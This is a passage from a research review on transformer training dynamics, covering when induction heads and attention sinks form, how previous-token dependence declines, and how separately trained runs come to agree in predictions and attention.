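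This group was still changing after step 17,500, so more was changing in stage 5 than the original measurements suggested. Part of the evidence comes from a two-dimensional map of the susceptibilities. Such maps can distort distances, but Wang and colleagues checked that the group stayed separate under different settings.

### What determines when induction heads appear

Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses only batch size and context length to predict when induction heads start to form, because model size had no significant effect. They trained models with three random seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, and the start times were nearly the same across seeds.

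The formula doesn't fit every model. For the batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens that Hoogland and colleagues used, it predicts that prefix-matching scores start to rise at about step 1,400. The induction circuit began to develop slowly at around step 2,000, close to the prediction, but the scores rose mainly after step 8,500. Their model had a much smaller vocabulary and no feed-forward layers, and either difference could have delayed the rise.

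The data also determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences from the bigram statistics of web text and varied two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is how often the same token follows the second time. The fitted boundary for induction heads to form was

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

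When a token repeats, the token that followed its earlier occurrence has to be the right prediction about 37 percent of the time if 10 percent of tokens are repeats, and about 89 percent of the time if only 1 percent are. On ordinary web text, models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, probably because short contexts contain few repeated pairs.

Bigram structure in the data also affected whether induction heads formed. In artificial sequences where the next token didn't depend on the current one except in repeats, no model formed induction heads by the prefix-matching test, even when repeats were frequent and reliable, though some other tests detected partial copying. This fits the usual order, in which models learn bigrams before they form induction heads. It doesn't show that they have to learn bigrams first, because the experiment changed the data and not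 the order of learning.

When induction heads formed, prefix-matching scores, which measure their attention pattern, rose slightly before the model became more accurate at continuing repeated sequences. Forming induction heads earlier didn't guarantee a lower final loss. With 1,024 tokens of context and a fixed total of 1 billion training tokens, larger batches made induction heads form after fewer training steps, but the final loss was lowest with batches of 64 sequences.

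### Induction heads and attention to the first token

In larger models, most of the heads that become strongly selective are not induction heads. Xu compared ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and counted attention sinks, the heads that favour the first token. In OLMo, three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but sinks were still only 7 percent of all heads at 117 billion. They reached 70 percent by the next checkpoint, at 264 billion.

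OLMoE had induction heads by 20 billion tokens, and half its heads were sinks by 419 billion. The induction heads may have formed much earlier, because the first public checkpoint is at 20 billion. The number of sinks increased gradually. OLMo's training data came from the same source, so the two models' different designs may explain why their curves differ.

Xu's main checkpoints for Pythia 1B are too far apart to show whether induction heads or sinks appeared first, but a separate measurement narrows down when induction heads formed. At step 512, the head that ended training as the strongest induction head had a selectivity of only 3.9, but by step 1,000 at least one head had reached 125. Adler and colleagues found that average attention stopped being enough for other Pythia models much earlier, around step 128.

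Averaging selectivity over all heads would therefore be a bad way to date the decline in previous-token dependence. The average would rise most while heads were turning into sinks, long after the model had begun using earlier tokens to predict the next one.

A head can also change a great deal before it becomes an induction head. Xu estimated the number of independent directions in which a head's output varied across texts. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while its attention to the induction target was still below the baseline. So the head's output already depended on the text before the head began doing induction.

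Induction heads do not always keep that role throughout training. In each model, the heads that first passed Xu's test and those that passed it at the end overlapped by only about a third. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had selectivities of 165 and 156, which later fell to 3 and 1. Some former induction heads became sinks, while others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token and remained important to the circuit. The final circuit was therefore not yet complete when the first induction head appeared.

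### Different seeds, different dates

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines how much the timing varies between runs, using five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. For each task, the researchers used one prompt and dated the ability to the point where the correct token became the model's top prediction.

On a prompt that required repeating a sequence, models of the same size succeeded at very different training steps, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. Larger models tended to succeed earlier, and all ten 160-million-parameter models and all ten 410-million-parameter models succeeded. When a model succeeded, the probability of the correct token jumped between two checkpoints, and some heads changed from nearly even attention to attending to the previous token or the token to be copied.

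This seems to conflict with Aoyama and colleagues, who found that seed had little effect and model size had none, but the two results date different events. Aoyama and colleagues dated the first rise in the best head's attention score, while the later date marks when the correct token beats every other candidate. In the earlier example of A B C A, an induction head can be active long before it raises B's logit enough for B to overtake D. The later date also depends on the prompt. Different examples of the same repetition task became solvable at different steps, although they relied on many of the same heads. On a simpler test, even small models learned early to complete "atten" with "tion" when the word had already appeared.

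In one task, the important change was which name a head attended to, rather than how narrowly it attended. The model had to finish a sentence with the correct one of two names. Before it succeeded, the head placed much of its attention on the wrong name, John, and afterwards it placed most of it on Mary.

These jumps needn't appear in the overall loss, which averages over a huge number of predictions. If the model learns different skills at different times, many abrupt improvements can add up to a smooth curve, so the absence of a loss drop is weak evidence that attention has not changed.

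### Abilities that appear and then fade

Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, found that a model can lose what it has learned, so these changes may not form a sequence in which each new ability adds to the last. They trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on text similar to simple children's stories, using five seeds. Most tests of word associations showed stable learning, but three of the eight tests of sentence structure peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then declined in every run.

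| Test | Accuracy at peak | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Order of adjectives | 89% | 64% |

In two further runs, the researchers transferred activations between the peak and final checkpoints to find where the model lost its end-of-sentence ability. The largest effects, 38 and 23 percentage points, were in the first three blocks, though the second was less clearly distinguishable from chance. Each run had one critical head, which differed between the runs. Some of the heads involved worsened performance on one test while improving it on another, so they seem to have acquired new functions and not simply deteriorated.

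Li and Sreedhar don't fully explain the decline, and they present it as a hypothesis from one small model. Some early successes may have come from short-range patterns. The word after a modal verb such as "could" is fairly predictable from the verb alone, so a model might do well on this test while it resembles a bigram table, then do worse once other context has more influence. Testing this would require measuring previous-token dependence at the peak and at the end. Without that measurement, gains and losses in ability don't show whether the model's reliance on bigrams has changed.

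### The order of events in each study

The table gives dates in each study's own units. An arrow means "before", and events joined by "with" fall in the same window or between the same checkpoints.

| Study and model | Order of events | Unit | Checkpoint spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | Use of about 50 tokens of context → loss bump with induction heads and in-context learning (1–3 billion) | Tokens | 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens |
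| Olsson and colleagues, larger models | Loss bump with induction heads and in-context learning (2.5–5 billion) | Tokens | Each doubling of steps |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two layers | Closest to bigrams (900) → common n-grams (900–6,500) → previous-token heads (from 6,500) → induction heads (8,500–17,000) | Steps | 10, mostly analysed every 100 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, one layer | Closest to bigrams with first use of position and gains on n-grams (900); no induction circuit | Steps | — |
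| Wang and colleagues, same two-layer model | Response to spaces changes (1,000) → induction circuit grows slowly (2,000) → grows rapidly (shortly before 10,000) | Steps | Maps at 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 |
| Aoyama and colleagues, GPT-2 models | Prefix-matching → accurate repetition | Tokens | 1 million at first, rising to 100 million |
| Xu, Pythia 1B | Three induction heads with first sinks (by 6 billion) → half of heads are sinks (by 300 billion) | Tokens | 1.1 to 6.3 billion around the first change |
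| Xu, OLMo 1B | Three induction heads (by 23 billion) → half of heads are sinks (by 264 billion) | Tokens | Roughly each doubling, from 2 billion |
| Xu, OLMoE | Three induction heads (by 20 billion) → half of heads are sinks (by 419 billion) | Tokens | Two- to fourfold steps, from 20 billion |
| *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Pythia 14M–410M | New attention patterns with correct answers, at dates that vary by seed | Steps | Each doubling to 512, then every 1,000 |
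| Li and Sreedhar, 11.5 million parameters | Three structural abilities peak (180–2,130) → decline | Steps | — |

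## Does it coincide with the model reusing one computation across inputs?

The decline in previous-token dependence overlaps with the period when a single model learns to reuse computation across many inputs. In the clearest case, the model first starts to use earlier tokens, and the reuse develops over a much longer stretch of training. The closest studies tracked this reuse but did not measure previous-token dependence, so the timing of that dependence has to be inferred from the losses and the design of the tasks.

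### What counts as reuse

A bigram table can give "sketch" and "car" a high probability after "this", but it stores them as separate entries and has no rule that "this" takes a singular noun. A model with shared structure would have such a rule and could apply it to nouns that never followed "this" in training.

That rule needs only the previous token, so a model can share structure across inputs while its predictions still depend entirely on that token. A model that memorised whole sentences would use distant tokens without sharing any structure. Neither property implies the other, so any link in their timing has to come from the data or from how networks learn.

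Researchers often look for shared structure with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a hidden variable from a model's activations. If one probe works for many inputs that share the variable but few tokens, the model represents the variable similarly across them. Tests on held-out cases show whether a rule extends beyond the training examples, but not where the network implements it. Ablating a component can show whether many inputs rely on it.

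### Hidden symbols in an artificial grammar

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) trains GPT-2-style transformers on sentences from a random grammar. A start symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands in the same way, and a third round of expansion produces the tokens. Every level has eight possible symbols. Each symbol has 2 rules that produce a pair and 16 that produce a triple, and pairs and triples are equally likely overall. The model predicts the last token of a sentence from all the tokens before it.

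Every symbol in the test sentences expands into a triple, so each sentence has 27 tokens. The symbol behind the first nine tokens can produce 65,536 different strings, but given the symbol, the string doesn't help predict the last token. A model that identifies the symbol can therefore treat all 65,536 strings alike. Memorising sentences would not work, because only about one training sentence in 8,192 has this shape. By the last checkpoint examined, at about 2.1 million steps, training had included roughly 33,000 such sentences, out of more than $10^{16}$ possible.

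The test loss fell in stages, and Parley calculated the plateaus from the grammar alone. On the first plateau, called stage 1a, the model uses trigram statistics but can't tell how the sentence ends. The last three tokens may form a triple, or the last two may be a pair that happens to follow another token. In stage 1b the model resolves this ambiguity. The two losses are approximately

$$L_{1a}\approx\ln(vf)+(1-f)\ln 2,\qquad L_{1b}\approx\ln(vf)$$

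where $v=8$ is the number of symbols and $f=1/4$ is the fraction of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows. The formulas give about 1.21 and 0.69 nats. To get from the first to the second, the model can check whether tokens 22 to 24 also form a triple. Two valid triples in a row rarely occur by accident, so the last three tokens then almost certainly form a triple too.

Parley trained linear probes to identify three hidden symbols at one checkpoint per stage.

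| Stage | What the loss matches | Symbol that becomes readable | Checkpoint (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Trigram statistics, with the ending ambiguous | None of the three | 1,024 |
| 1b | Trigram statistics, with the ending resolved | The one behind tokens 22–24 | 16,384 |
| 2 | Best prediction from the rules for the last nine tokens | The one behind tokens 19–21 | 262,144 |
| 3 | Best prediction from the full grammar | The one behind tokens 1–9 | 2,097,152 |

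Each symbol became readable in the same interval between checkpoints as the loss drop that depends on it. But each checkpoint comes at 8 or 16 times the step count of the one before, so the results can't show whether the representation came shortly before the drop, with it or after it.

Parley did not measure attention patterns or previous-token dependence, but the loss gives indirect evidence of the latter. By a rough calculation, a model that used only the latest token could not get much below 1.9 nats on the test sentences. The model's loss on the first plateau was about 1.2 nats, so it was already using at least one more token. A table with 64 rows could hold trigram statistics, so they need no shared structure. None of the three hidden symbols was readable yet. In this model, previous-token dependence therefore fell before the probed structure appeared. The useful context then grew further,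 to eight tokens in stage 2 and 26 in stage 3.

The probes show that the symbols are readable, but they don't show whether the model uses them. For stages 2 and 3, the calculated losses are some evidence that it does, because a model can reach them only with information about the earlier groups of tokens. Stage 1b is less certain. Only an all-triple sentence is 27 tokens long, and Parley padded shorter ones, so a model could in principle recognise the test sentences by their lack of padding. The final model processed sentences of other lengths in much the same way, so this shortcut is an unlikely explanation for the later stages.

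Having to work out a sentence's shape also changed how the network organised the computation. When every training sentence had the same shape, a three-layer model reached the best prediction for stage 1 after its first layer, for stage 2 after its second and for stage 3 after its third. With varying shapes, models with 6 or 12 layers identified the hidden symbols by the middle of the network and used the second half to refine the prediction. No three-layer model in Parley reached the final loss on varying shapes.

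### Grammatical rules in small language models

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change on ordinary text. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web pages for 2,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. They then tested whether the models preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches".

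For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues identified the phrase that contains the contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", and checked whether either version occurred word for word in the training text. In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on pairs with a match reached 80 percent before accuracy on the other pairs did. The lag ranged from 100 to 900 steps across five grammatical phenomena and three training runs. A sixth phenomenon met the initial selection criteria but showed no lag, and they left it out of the main analysis.

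The lag suggests that the model learned particular phrases first and a more general rule later. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced lags as long, so group size doesn't explain it. But word frequency might, because phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which models tend to learn sooner whether or not they switch from memorising phrases to applying a rule.

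The researchers also measured attention from the word that differs within each pair to the earlier word that determines its form. They compared step 100 with the checkpoint at which accuracy on the unseen phrases reached 80 percent, which fell between steps 600 and 1,100. In one test of subject–verb agreement, this attention rose in only 13 of the 64 heads, by at most 0.35, and fell in nearly all the others. For determiner–noun agreement, it rose by about 0.8 in one head and fell by 0.65 in another head in the same layer. Attention entropy fluctuated early in training and later often levelled off or fell. A few heads had taken on a new role, but attention had not sharpened uniformly across the model.

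These attention weights are a poor stand-in for previous-token dependence. In four of the paper's five examples, the word that determines the right form comes immediately before the word that has to agree with it, as in "this sketch" and "Paula references", so a model could get these right using only the previous token. Muckatira and colleagues also measured attention at the position of the agreeing word, after the model had already given that word its probability. The heads they identified can affect later predictions, including the rest of a word split into several tokens, but they can't explain why the model expected "sketch" after "this".

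They also tested for a representation common to many sentences. They averaged the difference in activations between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with phrases from the training text, then used this average to classify sentences with unseen phrases as grammatical or ungrammatical. Accuracy generally improved during training, most clearly for three phenomena, but stayed close to chance for one kind of subject–verb agreement. The differences also came to vary in more directions, so the model did not reduce each rule to a single direction. Meanwhile, the training loss fell smoothly from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000.

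### A shared rule for modular addition

Modular addition makes it easier to test for a shared rule. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained small transformers to add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 97, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and the other half for testing. A model that memorises each answer separately will fail on the test half, while one that has found the rule will succeed.

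Verma measured how similar the heads' attention patterns were and how much attention entropy varied between heads. In the main setting, with four layers of eight heads, average similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the models generalised. It later fell to 0.88 while accuracy held, and the variation in entropy increased. If specialised heads had made the rule possible, we would expect the heads to differ before generalisation, not mainly afterwards.

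Similarity isn't a reliable sign of generalisation either. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, strongly affects whether these models generalise. At the highest weight decay, all heads developed identical attention patterns, but the models failed to generalise. In one very long run, similarity returned to 0.99 as test accuracy fell to 0.46.

In another experiment, Verma reset two of the eight heads to new random weights when the differences between heads were greatest. All the models still generalised, and their final accuracy did not change measurably. But heads in these models mostly diverge after generalisation, so the experiment mainly tests whether a model needs its specialised heads to keep the rule rather than to learn it.

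The models did not need attention to generalise. Verma trained 70 plain feed-forward networks, 70 LSTMs and 70 Mamba models across a range of weight decay values. Of these, 13 feed-forward networks, 22 LSTMs and 46 Mamba models generalised. At the highest weight decay, all ten models of each kind did.

Verma did not measure previous-token dependence, but the task largely determines when that dependence must fall. The input consists of the two numbers and a final token, always the same, that marks where the answer goes. A model that depended on the final token alone would give every pair the same answer, and even memorising the training pairs requires both numbers. The transformer must therefore stop depending on the final token alone as it fits the training data, before it finds the rule that works on the test half.

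The attention that brings in the two numbers does not have to be selective. Addition gives the same result in either order, so an even average of the two numbers' vectors can contain all the information needed to compute the sum. Verma cites Yıldırım (2026), in which models with uniform attention avoided the delay before generalisation, even without weight decay.

### Belief states

For data from a hidden Markov model, theory specifies what different inputs should have in common. Such a process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can keep a running probability for each hidden state, called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update after token $x$ as

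$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Here $\eta$ lists the current probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The vector $\mathbf 1$ contains only ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One of their examples is a process that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next. An observer who starts with no idea of the state updates their beliefs as follows.

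| Tokens seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random digit is next | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The sequences 0 1 and 1 1 end in the same token but lead to different predictions, so the latest token is not enough to determine the prediction. But every sequence that ends in 0 1 leads to the same belief state. A model that tracks belief states therefore uses earlier tokens and shares one representation among many inputs.

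Belief states can also differ when the next-token predictions agree. After 0 1 and after 1 0, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities of longer continuations differ. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers represent such differences, using a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. They fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the belief states. Distances between the belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between the model's representations, while differences in next-token predictions explained 31 percent.

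In a simpler process with three hidden states and three tokens, they found that belief states emerged gradually during training. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, followed this process in more detail, using 16 four-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and about 142,000 parameters each. Each sequence had ten tokens.

Farrugia-Roberts measured how far the loss was above the best possible value and how much error a linear probe made in recovering the belief states. Over 10 million steps, both fell together, roughly as power laws. The models came to encode belief states gradually, with no sudden jump. In one run of 100 million steps, the probe error later rose and seemed to level off. This may be because a small transformer can't represent the exact belief states and settles on an approximation.

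The parallel between the two errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because in this process the three next-token probabilities determine the three belief probabilities. A model that predicts well therefore almost has to carry the same information in its activations. The process with 36 belief states would be a better test of timing, because a model can predict its next token without distinguishing all of them. Farrugia-Roberts also stresses that the result is only a correlation. The study did not measure attention or previous-token dependence. The probe error is at best a stand-in for either, since accurate belief states depend on earlier tokens.

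Larger models also encode belief states, but there is little evidence about when they start to do so. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight states subtly influenced its choice of words. A new 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text learned to track the variable. A linear probe explained 49 percent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs and identified the current state 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer.

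For another model, trained on text in which the variable jumped between states at random, the figure was 41 percent of the variance on the same test documents. Most of the readable information therefore came from recognising how each state affects the words, not from learning which states tend to follow one another. Jerpelea examined only fully trained models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) follows pretrained models as they read a single long sequence, not over the course of training. It reports weaker belief-state representations in the first 250 tokens, where the models' predictions are also still poor.

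### Precondition or joint effect?

A model has to use earlier tokens before it can share a variable that depends on them. In modular addition and the hidden Markov processes, a fall in previous-token dependence is therefore, by definition, a precondition for sharing. The evidence that selective attention is also a precondition is weaker.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) provides the best support. In one task, a transformer sees examples from a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols and has to predict the next output. Its attention maps barely changed between steps 100,000 and 150,000, while its probabilities moved closer to the correct ones and its internal representation of uncertainty became more finely graded. Removing one head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other head. So attention settled first, and the model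 then refined a representation that serves every mapping. This order is consistent with selective attention being a precondition for reusing one computation, but the order would be the same if attention were just quicker to learn.

Results from other architectures suggest that attention is not necessary. Agarwal and colleagues also trained models to track hidden Markov processes with five states, with a new process for every sequence. The uncertainty of a Mamba model, which has no attention, was off by an average of 0.024 bits, compared with 0.049 for a transformer, and its activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. An LSTM failed, with an error of 0.41 bits. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's ability to adjust what it carries forward based on the input. If they are right, tracking these processes requires some form of selection, and attention is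 only one way to provide it.

Alternatively, fitting the data may produce both changes. Parley predicted the plateaus from the grammar without reference to attention. The plateaus in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* also occur at the losses of n-gram predictors, and those losses depend only on the data.

The number of possible contexts may also explain why sharing would come later than the first use of earlier tokens. With eight possible tokens, a model needs 64 separate entries to cover every context of two tokens, but nearly 17 million for eight tokens and about $3\times10^{23}$ for 26. The grammar rules out many of these contexts, but too many remain to learn one by one. A model can therefore begin to use earlier tokens without sharing anything, but it has to share more as it extends its context to lower the loss further.

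This explanation fits more of the evidence than the view that selective attention has to come first. It accounts for the order of events in Parley's grammar and for the success of models without attention. It also allows rules such as the one for "this" to develop while the previous token is still enough. But no experiment here delayed selective attention to check whether shared structure still formed on time. Parley's grammar would suit that test because its hidden symbols and expected losses are already known.

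## Does it coincide with separately trained models coming to agree?

The two do not coincide in any simple way. When language models begin to use context, the predictions of runs that differ only in random seed first become less similar. In larger models, they become more similar again later, around the time that distant text starts to improve predictions. Small transformers trained on a first-order Markov chain come to share internal structure even though the next token in their data depends only on the latest one.

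### Three kinds of agreement

Two models agree in their outputs if they give the next token similar probabilities in the same contexts. They agree in their attention if they attend to the same tokens, or if heads in one model have counterparts in the other with similar attention maps. They agree in their internal subspaces if each model's predictions rely on a small set of directions in its activations, and those directions carry the same information in both models.

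Each kind of agreement can occur without the others. Suppose two models give B a probability of 0.95 after the sequence A B C A, one using an induction head in layer 5 and the other in layer 7. Their outputs agree and both attend to B, but their heads would not match in a layer-by-layer comparison. Two models that ignore their input and predict overall token frequencies would also agree in their outputs, whatever their heads attended to.

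### Agreement rises, falls and rises again

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the outputs of repeated training runs. They used PolyPythia, a public set of Pythia models trained with several seeds, and took five runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For a context $c$, they define convergence as

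$$\text{conv}(c)=-\,\mathbb E_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two runs of the same model. They averaged this over contexts from 4,662 tokens of held-out text. A value of zero means perfect agreement, and more negative values mean less agreement.

Earlier studies correlated the runs' token-by-token losses. This measure is insensitive to scale and can also miss agreement. Two untrained models both assign almost equal probability to every token, so their predictions nearly agree, but their losses are uncorrelated because the small variations in them are noise.

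Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases.

| Training steps | Agreement between runs | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Hardly changes | Close to uniform |
| 16–256 | Rises sharply | Approach the unigram distribution |
| 256–2,000 | Falls sharply | Leave the unigram distribution |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Benefit more from distant context |

The runs were therefore most alike when they predicted little more than token frequencies. Larger models recovered more of their agreement after step 2,000, and recovered it faster. The loss fell throughout training, but the smallest models disagreed about as much at the end as at the start.

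Agreement also varied between tokens. Runs stayed fairly close on frequent tokens and function words, but on rare tokens they ended further apart than before training. Some of the closest agreement was on word endings such as "ptions" and "oration", probably because the preceding fragment leaves few alternatives. A model that relied on the previous token alone could predict these endings well.

The pattern was broadly similar when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Repeated runs of BERT also diverged and then slowly converged, although those runs had no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the learning rate was still rising early in training, which may have affected the phases. The learning rate can't fully explain the differences between models, because the three smallest had the same learning rates but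 differed in how well their runs agreed.

### Which use of context do these phases track?

The sharp divergence doesn't coincide neatly with the decline in previous-token dependence. As a model's predictions move away from the unigram distribution, they may first approach bigram probabilities, as in Chang and Bergen's models, which increases dependence on the previous token. Fehlauer and colleagues did not compare their models with bigram probabilities, so the 256–2,000 phase may include both this rise and the start of the decline.

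Other Pythia results suggest that earlier tokens had begun to matter by then. In Adler and colleagues' test, average attention stopped being enough at around step 128, slightly before agreement between runs peaked. But the order is uncertain because the two studies used different measures, and each checkpoint came at twice the step count of the one before.

The later rise in agreement is linked to models' use of much longer contexts. Fehlauer and colleagues measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text when it sees the preceding 400 tokens instead of 50. Like Hoogland and colleagues' score, this measure is insensitive to changes in how models use very short contexts. It began to rise at about step 2,000, or 4.2 billion training tokens, within the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their larger models.

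Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help stabilise training. They didn't remove or delay these heads, so their only evidence is that the changes happened at about the same time.

### How runs can improve and still grow apart

Models can all get closer to the true distribution while getting further from one another if they learn about different contexts at different times. Suppose that A is followed by either B or D, depending on which of four equally likely contexts came earlier. Two of the contexts lead to B and two lead to D. Two training runs both start by giving each token a probability of 0.5. Each run then learns one context of each kind, giving the right token 0.9 there, but the two runs learn different pairs. Later, both runs learn all four.

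| What the runs have learned | Loss of each run (nats) | Divergence between runs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the frequencies after A | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two contexts each, none in common | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| All four contexts | 0.11 | 0 |

The loss falls at every stage, while agreement disappears and then returns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that real runs from the same family of models learn the same abilities at different steps. If this explanation is right, agreement may never return in the smallest models because they lack the capacity to learn all the contexts, so each run learns a different subset.

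But more confident predictions can also differ more from each other. Two models that spread their probability almost evenly across tokens must make similar predictions, but they can differ widely once each puts 0.9 on a different token. The divergence may therefore partly reflect growing confidence, and Fehlauer and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

### The same timetable for attention to the previous position

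PolyPythia models developed attention to the previous token on almost the same schedule, even while their predictions were growing less alike. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured how much each head attended to the previous position in sentences from English stories. The study covered nine seeds at each of four model sizes and followed the highest-scoring head at every checkpoint.

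This attention emerged between roughly steps 512 and 2,000 in all four sizes, with very similar curves across seeds. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The head's location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

So separate training runs can develop a type of head at similar times even as their next-token predictions become less alike. Trott studied attention patterns and did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. Because such heads can contribute to the induction circuit, the timing of their development isn't enough to date the decline in previous-token dependence.

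### Models agree on the tokens more than on the heads

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared attention across 67 finished models with up to 117 billion parameters. For head $h$ and token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, they calculated

$$m^{(h)}_j=\frac1n\sum_i \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\,\big\|\tilde v^{(h)}_j\big\|$$

Here $\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $\tilde v^{(h)}_j$ is the vector the head would write if it attended only to $j$. Summing this over heads shows which tokens the model as a whole attends to most, and summing it over tokens shows how much each head contributes.

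The models ranked the tokens in largely the same order. With the effect of position removed, each model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66 on the same text, and 0.02 with their consensus on a different text. Ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds each had a correlation of about 0.94 with the average of the other nine.

The distribution over heads was much more specific to the model. It barely changed from one set of texts to another, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between models with different architectures was only 0.37. Heads in different models have no natural one-to-one match, so this comparison grouped them by relative depth. Models from different families that shared an architecture had a correlation of 0.82, so much of the disagreement comes from architecture rather than from differences between training runs.

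Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked for individual heads that recur when only the random seed changes. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, most of them 50 times. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention maps in the same layer of every other run, then averaged those similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth.

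Part of this difference may arise because some heads are easier to match across runs than others. Heads in the early and late layers closely resembled others in their own layer, so they had many possible counterparts, while heads in the middle layers were more distinctive. Weight decay made the heads of deeper models considerably more consistent across runs but barely changed how well the models predicted text.

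### When attention comes to agree

An additional experiment by Maiorca and colleagues comes closest to a joint measurement. They followed one run of Pythia 410M through 28 checkpoints and compared the tokens it attended to with the average of four finished models from other families. They also fitted a bigram model to similar text and tested both on the same 60 passages.

Agreement stayed near zero while Pythia's loss was above the bigram model's 2.51 bits per character. It rose after the loss fell below that value and had almost reached its final level of 0.84 by step 8,000. The loss kept falling well after that.

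This looks like evidence that models agree once they stop relying on the previous token alone, but the threshold is only approximate. Maiorca and colleagues fitted the bigram model to 440 passages, whereas Pythia was trained on far more text. Pythia could therefore have beaten the bigram model through better estimates of token-pair frequencies, without using earlier tokens. It could also have begun to use earlier tokens before its loss fell to the bigram model's.

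The measure itself also produces some of the coincidence. While attention is nearly even, a model has no clear ranking of tokens for other models to match, so this kind of agreement can't appear until attention becomes selective. The comparison was with finished models, so it doesn't show whether several runs would have agreed with one another at the same early step.

The experiment shows that different kinds of agreement need not appear together. The Pythia runs' predictions were most similar to each other at step 256, but those predictions were close to token frequencies, so the runs' loss was almost certainly still above the bigram model's. Their agreement with finished models about where to attend would then have been close to zero.

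Separately trained transformers may develop similar attention because they solve the same prediction problem, and the similarity may not originate in attention itself. Maiorca and colleagues also measured how strongly each input token influenced later predictions in four Mamba models, which have no attention. The resulting token rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the transformers' attention consensus, compared with 0.50 for one transformer measured in the same way. The researchers also prove that, under certain smoothness and dependence assumptions, models with similar predictions must have similar patterns of influence.

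### Extracting an algorithmic core

Comparing attention maps can miss agreement between two networks that use different heads for the same computation. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) instead uses a five-step method to look for a small subspace of a layer's activations that a model needs for a task.

1. Run the model on many inputs and record the activations as the rows of a matrix $H$, after subtracting their average.
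2. Calculate how the relevant outputs would respond to a small change in each activation. These derivatives form a second matrix, $J$.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to $HJ^{\mathsf T}$. This finds directions in which the activations vary and to which the outputs are sensitive.
4. Keep the strongest of these directions, which span the core.
5. Test the core by ablation. It is sufficient if the model still performs the task with only the core, and necessary if removing the core reduces performance to about chance.

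The third step requires both properties because either one alone can mislead. Activations may vary a lot in a direction that doesn't affect the output, or the output may be sensitive to a direction in which the activations never vary.

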